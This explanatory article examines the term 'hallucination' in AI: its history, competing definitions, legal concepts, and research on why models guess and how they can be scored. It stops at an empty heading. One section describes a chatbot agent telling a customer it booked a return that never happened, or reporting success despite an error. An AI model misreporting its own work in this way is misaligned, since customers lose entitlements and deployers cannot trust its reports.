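# How the word "hallucination" shapes AI regulation, liability and product claims

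## What "hallucination" means and where the word came from

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" is the everyday name for false or unsupported output that a system presents as fact. Examples include an invented court case, a wrong date of birth, or a summary with a detail that the original article lacks. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes the Merriam-Webster dictionary's definition, a "plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm." Researchers used the word first but have never agreed on one meaning, and it has since spread to advertising, court rulings and public policy without one.

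For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday in May 2025 and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Someone who calls those three birthdays hallucinations might mean that they are false, that the model had no basis for them, or that it gave them without any sign of doubt even though the prompt allowed it not to answer. The birthdays are hard to classify in the sense that was standard around 2020, which concerned faithfulness to a source text, because the model was given no source text.

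### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. To write an answer, the software picks a likely candidate, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so asking for the same person's birthday three times can produce three different dates. Developers build the model in two stages. In pretraining, the model adjusts to a huge body of text by predicting what comes next. In post-training, developers refine it, often to reduce false answers. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns regularities such as spelling far more reliably than facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

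Usama Fayyad, who directs an AI institute at Northeastern University, calls AI chatbots "glorified auto-complete" in the university's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they 'hallucinate'?*. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but Kalai and colleagues warn against treating it as an explanation of their errors, since a human speaker also produces one word at a time. Their mathematical analysis predicts errors in any model that developers fit to the overall distribution of language, whether or not it works word by word.

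A model on its own doesn't look anything up. With retrieval, software searches the web or a company's files and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Grounding refers to whether the source an answer relies on supports what the answer says.

A model can retrieve a source and still give an answer that is not grounded in it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of Freedonia, which the user places on the east coast above New York. The retrieved page explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a 1933 Marx Brothers film and has no real capital, but the model answers "Freedstadt" anyway. An answer can also be grounded in its source and still be false. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with an incident from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the generated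 summary that accompanies search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

A model abstains when it declines to answer or says it does not know, which can greatly affect how often it is wrong. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, its o4-mini model abstained 1% of the time and its later gpt-5-thinking-mini 52%. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. A scoreboard that counts only right answers therefore ranks o4-mini slightly higher.

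### From a wanted effect to a fault

The word "hallucination" comes from the Latin *hallucinari*, meaning "to wander in the mind". Psychiatrists in the 18th and 19th centuries narrowed it to mean false perceptions without an external stimulus, as Li, Wang and colleagues write in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025).

In its early uses in computing, "hallucination" described something researchers wanted. Mjolsness (1986) set out in a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, to design a network that would settle into clean fingerprint patterns, so that a noisy print would produce the matching clean one. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, worked on the tiny faces in surveillance images. Their algorithm learned fine facial detail from other photographs, then enlarged images as small as 12 by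 16 pixels to 96 by 128. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," they wrote. The method beat standard interpolation on faces but did worse on a collection of mostly outdoor scenes. They noted that the enlargement adds no new information, but they expected a person who saw the sharper picture to be much more confident about whether they knew the face. That observation partly anticipates the later complaint about chatbots, although the paper used the word approvingly.

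By 2018, researchers were using "hallucination" to mean a fault. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". They devised a way to provoke such translations and found that many common types of translation system were susceptible. Liu and colleagues trace the idea in language research to translation work of this kind. Image researchers also came to use the word for a fault. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) describe later work on captioning and object detection in which a hallucination is an object that appears in the software's output but not in the picture.

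Researchers working on summarisation gave the word its first careful definition for documents. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any span of it was "not supported by the input document", even if it was true. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that is not there. Their annotators compared one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries.

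In one of their examples, an article about the London mayoral election never gives the year. A model's summary correctly added "2016", and so did a summary written by a BBC journalist. Under the 2020 definition, both additions are hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues accepted this because they thought background knowledge could improve a summary, but in practice over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

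*A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reports that recent work on large language models used "hallucination" only for statements that are not factual or that nobody can verify. In about three years, at least in that branch of research, the correct "2016" had stopped counting as a hallucination, and researchers were checking statements against the world rather than the document.

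The public took up the word in the same period. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for papers from January 2013 to October 2023 and collected 333 definitions, finding little agreement among them and some contradictions. Hardly any of the definitions from outside computer science predated the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The sense itself is older than ChatGPT. In July 2021 Facebook, now Meta, warned that its BlenderBot 2 chatbot was prone to hallucinations, by which it meant confident statements that are not true. Google may still have popularised the term in response to ChatGPT, as Fayyad says.

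### Four definitions and what each one catches

"Hallucination" now has at least four meanings. The oldest is *unfaithful to a source*, which is still used wherever a system works from documents. The second is *false about the world*. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the first "faithfulness hallucination" and the second "factuality hallucination".

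Other researchers treat factual error as separate from hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), makes this distinction and judges extrinsic hallucinations against the model's training data, whereas Maynez and colleagues had used the input document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction. Checking factuality requires an outside authority, they reason, while checking for hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. On this view, a model that accurately repeats a falsehood from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated, though the same answer would be a hallucination under the 2026 survey's definition.

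The third meaning is *confidently wrong*, and Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for it most strictly in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They reason that current models are fluent by default, so "plausible" no longer excludes anything, and that an error is dangerous when the reader gets no cue to check it. They therefore do not count a wrong answer that begins "I am not sure but maybe", because it gives that cue. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors: 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. OpenAI uses two definitions within a single text. Its opening paragraph defines hallucinations as answers that a model "confidently generates"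 and that are untrue, while a few lines later they are "plausible but false statements", with no mention of confidence.

The fourth meaning is *any incorrect or misleading output*. In Li and colleagues' formal version of it, a response to a question *q* is a hallucination if it falls outside *F(q)*, the set of acceptable answers. They include failures to follow instructions, errors of logic, and even true statements that the model reached by bad reasoning or without support in its training data, because they consider such correctness luck. They concede that, read literally, the formula also counts a right answer in unfamiliar wording as a hallucination. It would also count "I don't know" as one, unless *F(q)* included that response.

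In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user gives a model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true. The table lists this answer with three others, the last of which is a hedged version of one of the birthdays DeepSeek gave.

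| Answer | Unfaithful to a source | False about the world | Confidently wrong | Outside the acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Holmes is fictional and has no real address" | Yes | No | No | Depends on who writes the list |
| A summary adds the correct year, absent from the article | Yes | No | No | Only if the list excludes it or the model had no basis for it |
| A search answer repeats an April Fool's story as fact | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
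| "I'm not sure, but maybe 15 June", for an autumn birthday | No source to compare | Yes | No | Yes |

Liu and colleagues think one definition can cover the others. Whoever runs a test must first specify what counts as true (a "reference world model"), which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by those specifications. The Holmes answer is a hallucination if the reference is the Baker Street passage, but not if it is the real world.

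This mostly moves the disagreement to the tester's choices. Under the scheme, a claim can also be labelled "unknown", which does not count against the model, so the verdict on "2016" depends on whether the tester treats the article as the complete record of events. But the scheme does make testers declare their choices. Liu and colleagues ask what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has reduced, and without a declared reference the figure has no definite meaning.

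### The legal terms

None of these definitions comes from the law, and a lawsuit over a false answer rests on older legal concepts. The possible defendants are usually the developer, which is the company that builds the model, and the deployer, which is the organisation that offers it to users in its own product or service. One company can be both, as Google is with AI Overview.

Fault-based liability requires proof that the defendant behaved carelessly or wrongfully. In negligence, its most familiar form, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused harm. Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was. For example, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by its defective product, though the claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

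Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, communicated to somebody else, that damages the person's reputation. In the United States, the claimant generally must also prove fault, which for a private individual usually means at least negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

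A deceptive trade practice is a claim or omission by a business that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against one without proving intent to deceive. Whether a claim about hallucinations is misleading can depend on which of the four definitions is used. A search tool that says only what its documents support is free of hallucinations in the 2020 sense, and its seller could advertise it that way even though it passes on every error in those documents.

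## The different failures the word covers

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's chatbot that a pair of headphones arrived on 3 March and asks for the last day to return them for a refund. The chatbot answers 31 March, which is 28 days after delivery. The shop's limit for headphones is 14 days, so the right answer was 17 March. The customer posts the headphones back on 24 March and the shop refuses the refund.

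Most people would call the chatbot's answer a hallucination, but the shop can't tell from that word what to fix, because at least six faults could have produced the same date. In the table, the shop is the deployer.

| Fault | How it leads to 31 March | What the chatbot's records show | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess | The chatbot had no copy of the policy, and 28 days is a common limit elsewhere | No policy in the model's input | The shop, by supplying the policy, or the developer, by training the model to abstain |
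| An outdated document | The search found last year's page, from before the shop cut its limit from 28 days to 14 | An old page, accurately repeated | The shop, by removing the old page |
| A misread document | The current page gives 14 days for electronics and 28 for clothing, and the model used the clothing line | The right page and an answer that contradicts it | The developer, by improving the model, or the shop, by checking answers against the page |
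| Two firms merged | The search found the policy of another shop with almost the same name | A page from the other shop's website | The shop, by limiting the search to its own site |
| Faulty reasoning | The model added the 14 days for returning goods to the 14 days that the shop allows itself to pay refunds | The right page, the right figures and a wrong calculation | The developer, by improving the model, or the shop, by calculating dates with ordinary software |
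| Agreement with a false premise | The customer mentioned a 28-day limit and the chatbot accepted it | The wrong figure in the customer's own message | The developer, by training the model to correct users, or the shop, by making the chatbot check the policy first |

The shop could have done something about all these faults, but the developer could have done nothing about the old page. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* sorts causes into two groups: bad prompts, and the model's own design, training or operation. The grouping helps assign repairs, because deployers and users write the prompts and only the developer can retrain a commercial model. But the old page fits neither group well, because the question wasn't badly worded and the model repeated the page correctly.

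Two failures are missing from the table. A model can contain a fact and still get it wrong, though no shop should rely on a model's training for its current terms. A chatbot that can carry out tasks may also report work it did not do, so the customer could lose the refund even if the chatbot gave the right deadline.

### Guesses where knowledge is missing

A model guesses when neither its training nor its input contains the answer and it gives one anyway. One sign is that the answer changes when somebody asks again, as Kalai's birthday did. Different models also tend to guess differently. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude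 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Consistent answers don't rule out a guess, though, since a chatbot might say 28 days every time because so many shops have that limit.

Models differ a good deal in how readily they guess. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a test of which people models recognise, found that some models mostly refused to describe little-known people, while others always produced a confident-looking biography. A deployer can remedy this guessing by supplying the missing fact, but making the model abstain is mainly up to the developer.

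### Why pretraining produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues explain guessing by linking the writing of statements to a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. They prove that a model which would do badly at judging must also make errors when it writes. The argument has four steps:

1. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. Write |*V*| and |*E*| for the number in each group.
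2. Set a test in which half of the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model to take the test. Find the probability that it assigns to each statement, and mark the statement valid if the probability is above 1/|*E*|.
4. Count the share of items that this method marks wrongly, which is the misclassification rate.

The rate at which the model writes errors then has a lower limit:

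error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The model will write an error fairly often if that error passes the threshold in step 3. When a valid statement falls below the threshold, it has too little probability, and much of the remaining probability has to go to errors.

The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model's output passes the threshold and how often the training text does. A small gap is a weak form of calibration, like that of a weather forecaster whose average predicted chance of rain matches how often it rains. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model with a large gap could fit its training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

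If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, then, ignoring abstention, one date is valid and 364 are errors. With no pattern to go on, a model might give every date the same probability, 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. It then marks every date as an error. This is correct for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. Since no date passes the threshold, δ is zero. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

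Kalai and colleagues assume in this argument that the training text is free of errors, and they expect real models, which learn from flawed text, to do worse.

A second theorem covers a whole population of such facts, some of them famous and some obscure. It uses the singleton rate, *sr*, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With at least 99% probability:

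error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 0.20. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. With δ at zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues drop the small terms and put the figure at 20%. With only a million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to about 0.12, and the minimum falls to about 8%.

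The trouble comes from facts the model has never seen, which nobody can count directly. Facts it has seen only once set the limit because they can stand in for the unseen ones, through an estimate that Alan Turing devised. If a fifth of a large sample consists of things that appeared only once, then about a fifth of future draws will be things the sample missed.

The theorem does not cover facts that appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get national capitals wrong. It also poorly explains why models have often invented book and article references, since publications usually appear in many places and their singleton rate should therefore be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors occur instead because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

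### Why test scores reward guesses

Post-training could teach a model to abstain instead, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues think models still guess because of how developers and researchers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so even a wild guess at a birthday raises the expected score. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its scale might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

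Their proposal is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The tester chooses a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer then costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) If the shop's chatbot has a 60% chance of being right about the refund limit, ordinary scoring gives it 0.6 points for answering and none for abstaining. With the penalty, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, and abstaining becomes the better choice. At an 80% chance the score is +0.2, so it should answer.

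Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of the time answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but under ordinary scoring it also reduced accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the questions stated a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the method raised all four models' average scores, including Gemini's, from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero without the method, which is worse than if it had answered nothing.

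A rerun of the comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, with no scoring rule in the question, again found that GPT-5-mini had the lower accuracy. When both models were instructed to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy had come from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues concede that these tests are less lifelike than ordinary ones, because real users rarely state a confidence threshold. They also assign much of the remedy to the people who run benchmarks. That is partly fair, but developers decide which scores to pursue and publish, and three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, itself a developer.

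### Facts that a model contains but misapplies

A model can also give a wrong answer to a question that it would answer correctly if the wording were different. Kim and colleagues call this error a semantic illusion, and they use "confabulation" for an error that no rewording corrects.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for this failure in three small open models. They put each trivia question to a model six times. They treated the fact as present in the model if all six answers were right, and as missing if all six were wrong. When they then changed the text around the question, the models gave wrong answers for about 4% to 14% of the facts treated as present, depending on the model and the wording. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after a prompt that asked for truthful and "meticulously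 accurate" responses.

Simhi and colleagues used steering to check whether the two groups really differed inside the models. Steering shifts a model's internal activity, while it runs, towards the pattern typical of correct answers. It adds no information, so it should help only where the model already contains the fact. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors where the fact was present, and 5% to 7% where it was missing. The gap appeared in every model and prompt style tested, which is good evidence for the distinction. Steering is a limited remedy, though, because it left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

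Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a more troublesome division, between guesses and false associations. A model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" probably has no information about Brenda Johnston. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace has plenty of information about Obama, but has misapplied his strong association with Chicago. To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the prediction changed. They classed an error as a false association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as a guess if it was not.

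Since that test defined the two groups, it can't also prove that they differ. But in separate measurements of the model's internal activity, false associations looked much like correct recall, and guesses did not. Methods that look for errors in this activity therefore worked better on guesses. In the Llama model, they scored 0.86 to 0.93 on guesses but only 0.48 to 0.69 on false associations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training the model to refuse worked on 82% of guesses and 33% of false associations. The false associations were also concentrated on well-known subjects, which are presumably what people ask about most.

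Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten open models handle questions with no available answer. Just before the first word of output, they compared the score of the most likely word to begin an answer with that of the most likely word to begin an abstention. The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in every model and on every set of questions, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. They traced this to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that favour an answer act early, and those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. They call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. A small program that read the same components made the choice between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage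 points more accurate.

This need not conflict with the finding of Cheang and colleagues that a model's internal activity reveals little about truth, because a signal that no answer is available is different from a signal that an available answer is false. The evidence so far is much stronger for the first signal than for the second. It also comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, although Nguyen and colleagues repeated their main result on models with up to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

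For facts of this kind, a deployer can test several wordings of common questions and keep the ones that produce correct answers, but only a developer can change how the model recalls the facts.

### Outdated and misread documents

When the shop's chatbot retrieves last year's policy and repeats it, the model has worked as intended, and its answer is grounded in the retrieved page but false. Comparing the answer with that page won't reveal the error, so the shop has to check the page's date. Penalizing the model for guessing would not help, because all the evidence in its input supports the answer of 28 days.

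A model's training can also be out of date. If the chatbot had learned the old limit in training, retrieving the current page would probably fix the error, whereas with a stale page, retrieval causes it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests outdated knowledge separately from gaps in knowledge. It also tests whether models invent a value that is missing from a document they were supposed to use. The shop's chatbot would make this error if it gave a deadline for sale items when the policy didn't cover them.

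When a model misreads a document, the document contains the right answer but the output contradicts it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary which claims that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports that the agency approved it in 2019. Sometimes the model seems to follow its training instead of the document. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001, but the model answers 1998. Because 1998 is correct, the contradiction does no harm. The same fault would make the shop's chatbot state the limit most shops use instead of the shop's own unusual one.

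A deployer can catch this failure by automatically comparing the answer with the document before the answer reaches the customer. A clearer policy page may also help, but fixing the underlying weakness is up to the developer.

### Merged identities, faulty reasoning and false premises

An AI answer can merge different people or firms into one, so that each detail is true of one of them but the answer as a whole is false. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this "entity conflation" and connects it with two German court rulings on AI answers. Checking the details one by one will not expose the error, because each has a genuine source. Comparing the sources can expose it, because they describe different people or firms. Whoever runs the search can keep them apart by using company registration numbers or other unique identifiers. The affected person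 or firm often has no access to the system, so the second shop in the refund example might never learn that a competitor's chatbot was quoting its policy.

In faulty reasoning, the model has the correct information but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The word was in the question, so no fact was missing. The model failed partly because it receives text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word and got the right answer, 1. A web search would probably not have helped V3, and giving a chatbot the refund policy does not help if it adds the wrong numbers together. For sums and dates, a deployer can have ordinary software do the calculation.

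People, too, tend to accept false premises. Kim and colleagues cite a classic psychology question, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Cossio lists an "overly confirmatory tendency" among the causes of hallucination that come from the prompt. A tester can check for this failure by removing the premise and seeing whether the answer changes. Users can avoid the problem by asking neutral questions, but it seems unreasonable to expect that of a customer, who is asking because they are unsure of the rule. Developers can train models to challenge false premises, and the shop can make its chatbot look up the limit before confirming one.

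### Agents that report work they did not do

An agent is a model with software that lets it act, such as by filling in forms or sending requests to other programs. For example, a customer might ask a shop's chatbot to book a return. The chatbot says it has, but the returns system never received a request. The customer waits for a label that never comes, and the 17 March return deadline passes. The shop can detect this failure by comparing the chatbot's message with the log of its actions. It could have prevented the harm by showing a confirmation only after the returns system issued a reference number.

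*HalluClear* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer screens, includes cases in which an agent invents missing history, so its record of the task contains things that never happened. An agent working from such a record could report a booking it never made. That would be a mistake, since the report would match the agent's record. If the returns system had sent back an error message and the agent still reported success, "misreport" would be the better word, because the output would contradict information in the agent's input.

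Simhi and colleagues use a similar distinction from a 2021 paper by Evans and colleagues. An answer is non-truthful if it is false, and dishonest if it departs from what the model internally represents as true. By that standard the Arctic fox answer was dishonest, though this stretches the ordinary meaning of "dishonest" because nothing in the experiment suggests an aim to deceive. Research on a model's internals can sometimes reveal a conflict between what the model contains and what it outputs, as with the abstention signals that Nguyen and colleagues found, but it has not shown why the model produces the conflicting output. For a deployer, the log is more useful evidence. If the record is false, the system needs better tracking of the task, but if a report contradicts an error message, the model needs retraining and its reports need independent checks.

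### Whether false output is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues hold that errors are inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have only been through pretraining. As a counterexample for other systems, they describe one that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never gives a false answer. By their first theorem, this system must have a large δ, so it would imitate ordinary text very poorly, but nobody requires a finished product to do that. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they add that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, and that a model can avoid hallucinating on those by abstaining.

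Cossio takes the opposite view, relying on the paper *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Its proof uses diagonalisation, a standard technique in the theory of computation. The proof lists every possible model, pairs each with a different question, and defines the correct answer to that question as something other than the model's answer. Every model is then wrong about at least one question, and an extension of the argument makes each wrong infinitely often. Cossio concludes that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations, and that safety-critical uses need outside safeguards such as human review.

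The two results are compatible because they define hallucination differently. In the diagonal proof, each question has exactly one correct answer, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that answer. Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. The calculator and database therefore hallucinate only under the diagonal proof's definition. That proof also defines its "correct answers" specifically to make the models fail, so it doesn't estimate how often a real model will be wrong about refunds.

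Some models already abstain very reliably in easy cases. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on about 200 invented species names and allowed "NA" as an answer. The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models. The small model gpt-5-nano did best, narrowly beating the full-size gpt-5. This fits a remark in OpenAI's summary that a small model can find it easier to recognise its limits, because a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows some has to judge how reliable its knowledge is.

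An invented species is about the clearest case for abstaining. False associations are much harder, as the 33% refusal rate shows, and an outdated page gives the model no reason to abstain. Even the calculator and database avoid false answers only while someone keeps the database correct. If the database still held last year's refund limit, the system would give the customer the wrong date, 31 March, without guessing.

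## Whether a single label leads to the wrong fixes

A shop that knows only that its chatbot "hallucinates" might buy a better search tool when the model's actual problem is calculating dates. Kim and colleagues think something similar happens in research, where loose use of the word hides the causes of errors and holds back remedies aimed at them. This criticism holds only if remedies work on some types of failure and not others, and if people choose the wrong remedy because the word hides the difference. There is good evidence that remedies work unevenly, but much less that the word causes bad choices.

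### What researchers check before they choose a remedy

Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers and found that 40% counted any factual error as hallucination, 21% counted output unfaithful to a source, 4% counted output that contradicts itself, and the rest defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 31 papers they examined further, 14 concluded that the model needed outside knowledge or retraining, at least for some errors. Most of those 14 had not checked whether rewording the question would remove the error.

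This finding is less damning than it sounds because the audit's "not tested" group includes papers to which the question did not apply. One of the 14, HalluLens, is a benchmark rather than a remedy.

The survey of first authors also complicates the claim that a single label leads to the wrong fixes. Most wanted to separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty but had not done so in their own work. Asked which distinctions matter most, 19 of the 24 chose whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it, and 18 chose whether the error comes from training or arises while the model is answering. They knew about these differences despite using a single word, but mostly did not measure them. A company shopping for a chatbot may not know about them, but nobody has surveyed such buyers in the same way.

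### Sorting errors by rewording the question

Kim and colleagues propose a cheap test for sorting wrong answers:

1. Ask the original question. If the answer is right, there is nothing to sort.
2. Ask about ten versions that mean the same and add no hints.
3. If any version gets a correct answer, label the error a semantic illusion.
4. If no version does, but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, label it expressed uncertainty.
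5. If every answer is both wrong and confident, label it a confabulation.

The researchers tried the test on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using short factual questions. They varied the wording of each question up to 30 times, the instructions, and the randomness of the model's word choice, which had five settings. Labels based on ten rewordings agreed well with labels based on all 30, scoring about 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

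The rule for semantic illusions is lenient, because a single correct answer is enough. On a typical question in that group, Gemma answered 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses. A model that picked at random among ten plausible answers, independently each time, would have a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Real answers to similar questions are not independent, so luck probably plays a smaller part than that. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings didn't reveal the answer, but this doesn't rule out luck. Simhi and colleagues used a stricter test, which required six correct answers out of six.

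Kim and colleagues also describe the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how much knowledge is out of the model's reach, because further rewordings can only move errors out of that group. If some errors leave the group by luck, the rate is not a true upper limit.

### What the 14 methods corrected

Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions, not the rewordings or the labels. The table gives the share of errors of each type and the results for the seven methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. The "invitation" is an instruction added during labelling that tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain.

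| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Errors missed, no invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Errors missed, with invitation | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Flagged errors corrected, no invitation | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Flagged errors corrected, with invitation | 2% | 30% | Under 1% |

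The correction rates are the strongest result. These methods fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but hardly any of the confabulations, a large gap compared with the variation among methods. The miss rates are less reliable because they varied enormously between methods.

The methods were also best at catching answers worded as uncertain, which are not hallucinations under Kim and colleagues' definition. A seller could therefore report a high detection rate for a tool that mostly finds answers a reader would already know to check.

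This finding may be circular, because a method that works by rewording is bound to fail on confabulations if they are defined as errors that no rewording corrects. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that do no rewording. Their reply is convincing for methods that bring in outside knowledge, but less so for methods that change how the model picks its words, since the sorting test also varied settings of that kind.

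The three methods that use outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the confabulations they flagged, even though outside knowledge should be the natural fix for a confabulation. They still did better than the other methods, but they corrected a larger share of the semantic illusions. They also flagged all types at similar rates, so they brought in outside knowledge whether or not the model lacked the fact. The 20% figure does not measure commercial retrieval, because only DRAG is built around retrieval. The other two methods come from a paper on editing the facts stored in a model and a paper on answers that miss what the user intended.

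Suppose a team's assistant makes 100 errors, divided as in the first row of the table. At the 20% rate, outside knowledge would correct at most seven of the 36 confabulations. Inviting the model to say "I don't know" costs almost nothing and would produce at least one sign of doubt in dozens of attempts on about 32 of them, but that is far from reliable abstention, and the user still gets no answer. Retrieval might well help with the 62 semantic illusions, but the team could be paying to retrieve facts that the model already contains. Better wording would be cheaper, if the team could find it.

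The shares may not hold in real use, because Kim and colleagues assembled the questions to study these types. The questions were trivia with one short answer each, and the models had no documents to read, so the experiment does not cover misread policies, outdated pages or arithmetic errors.

### Larger models and the facts they fail to recall

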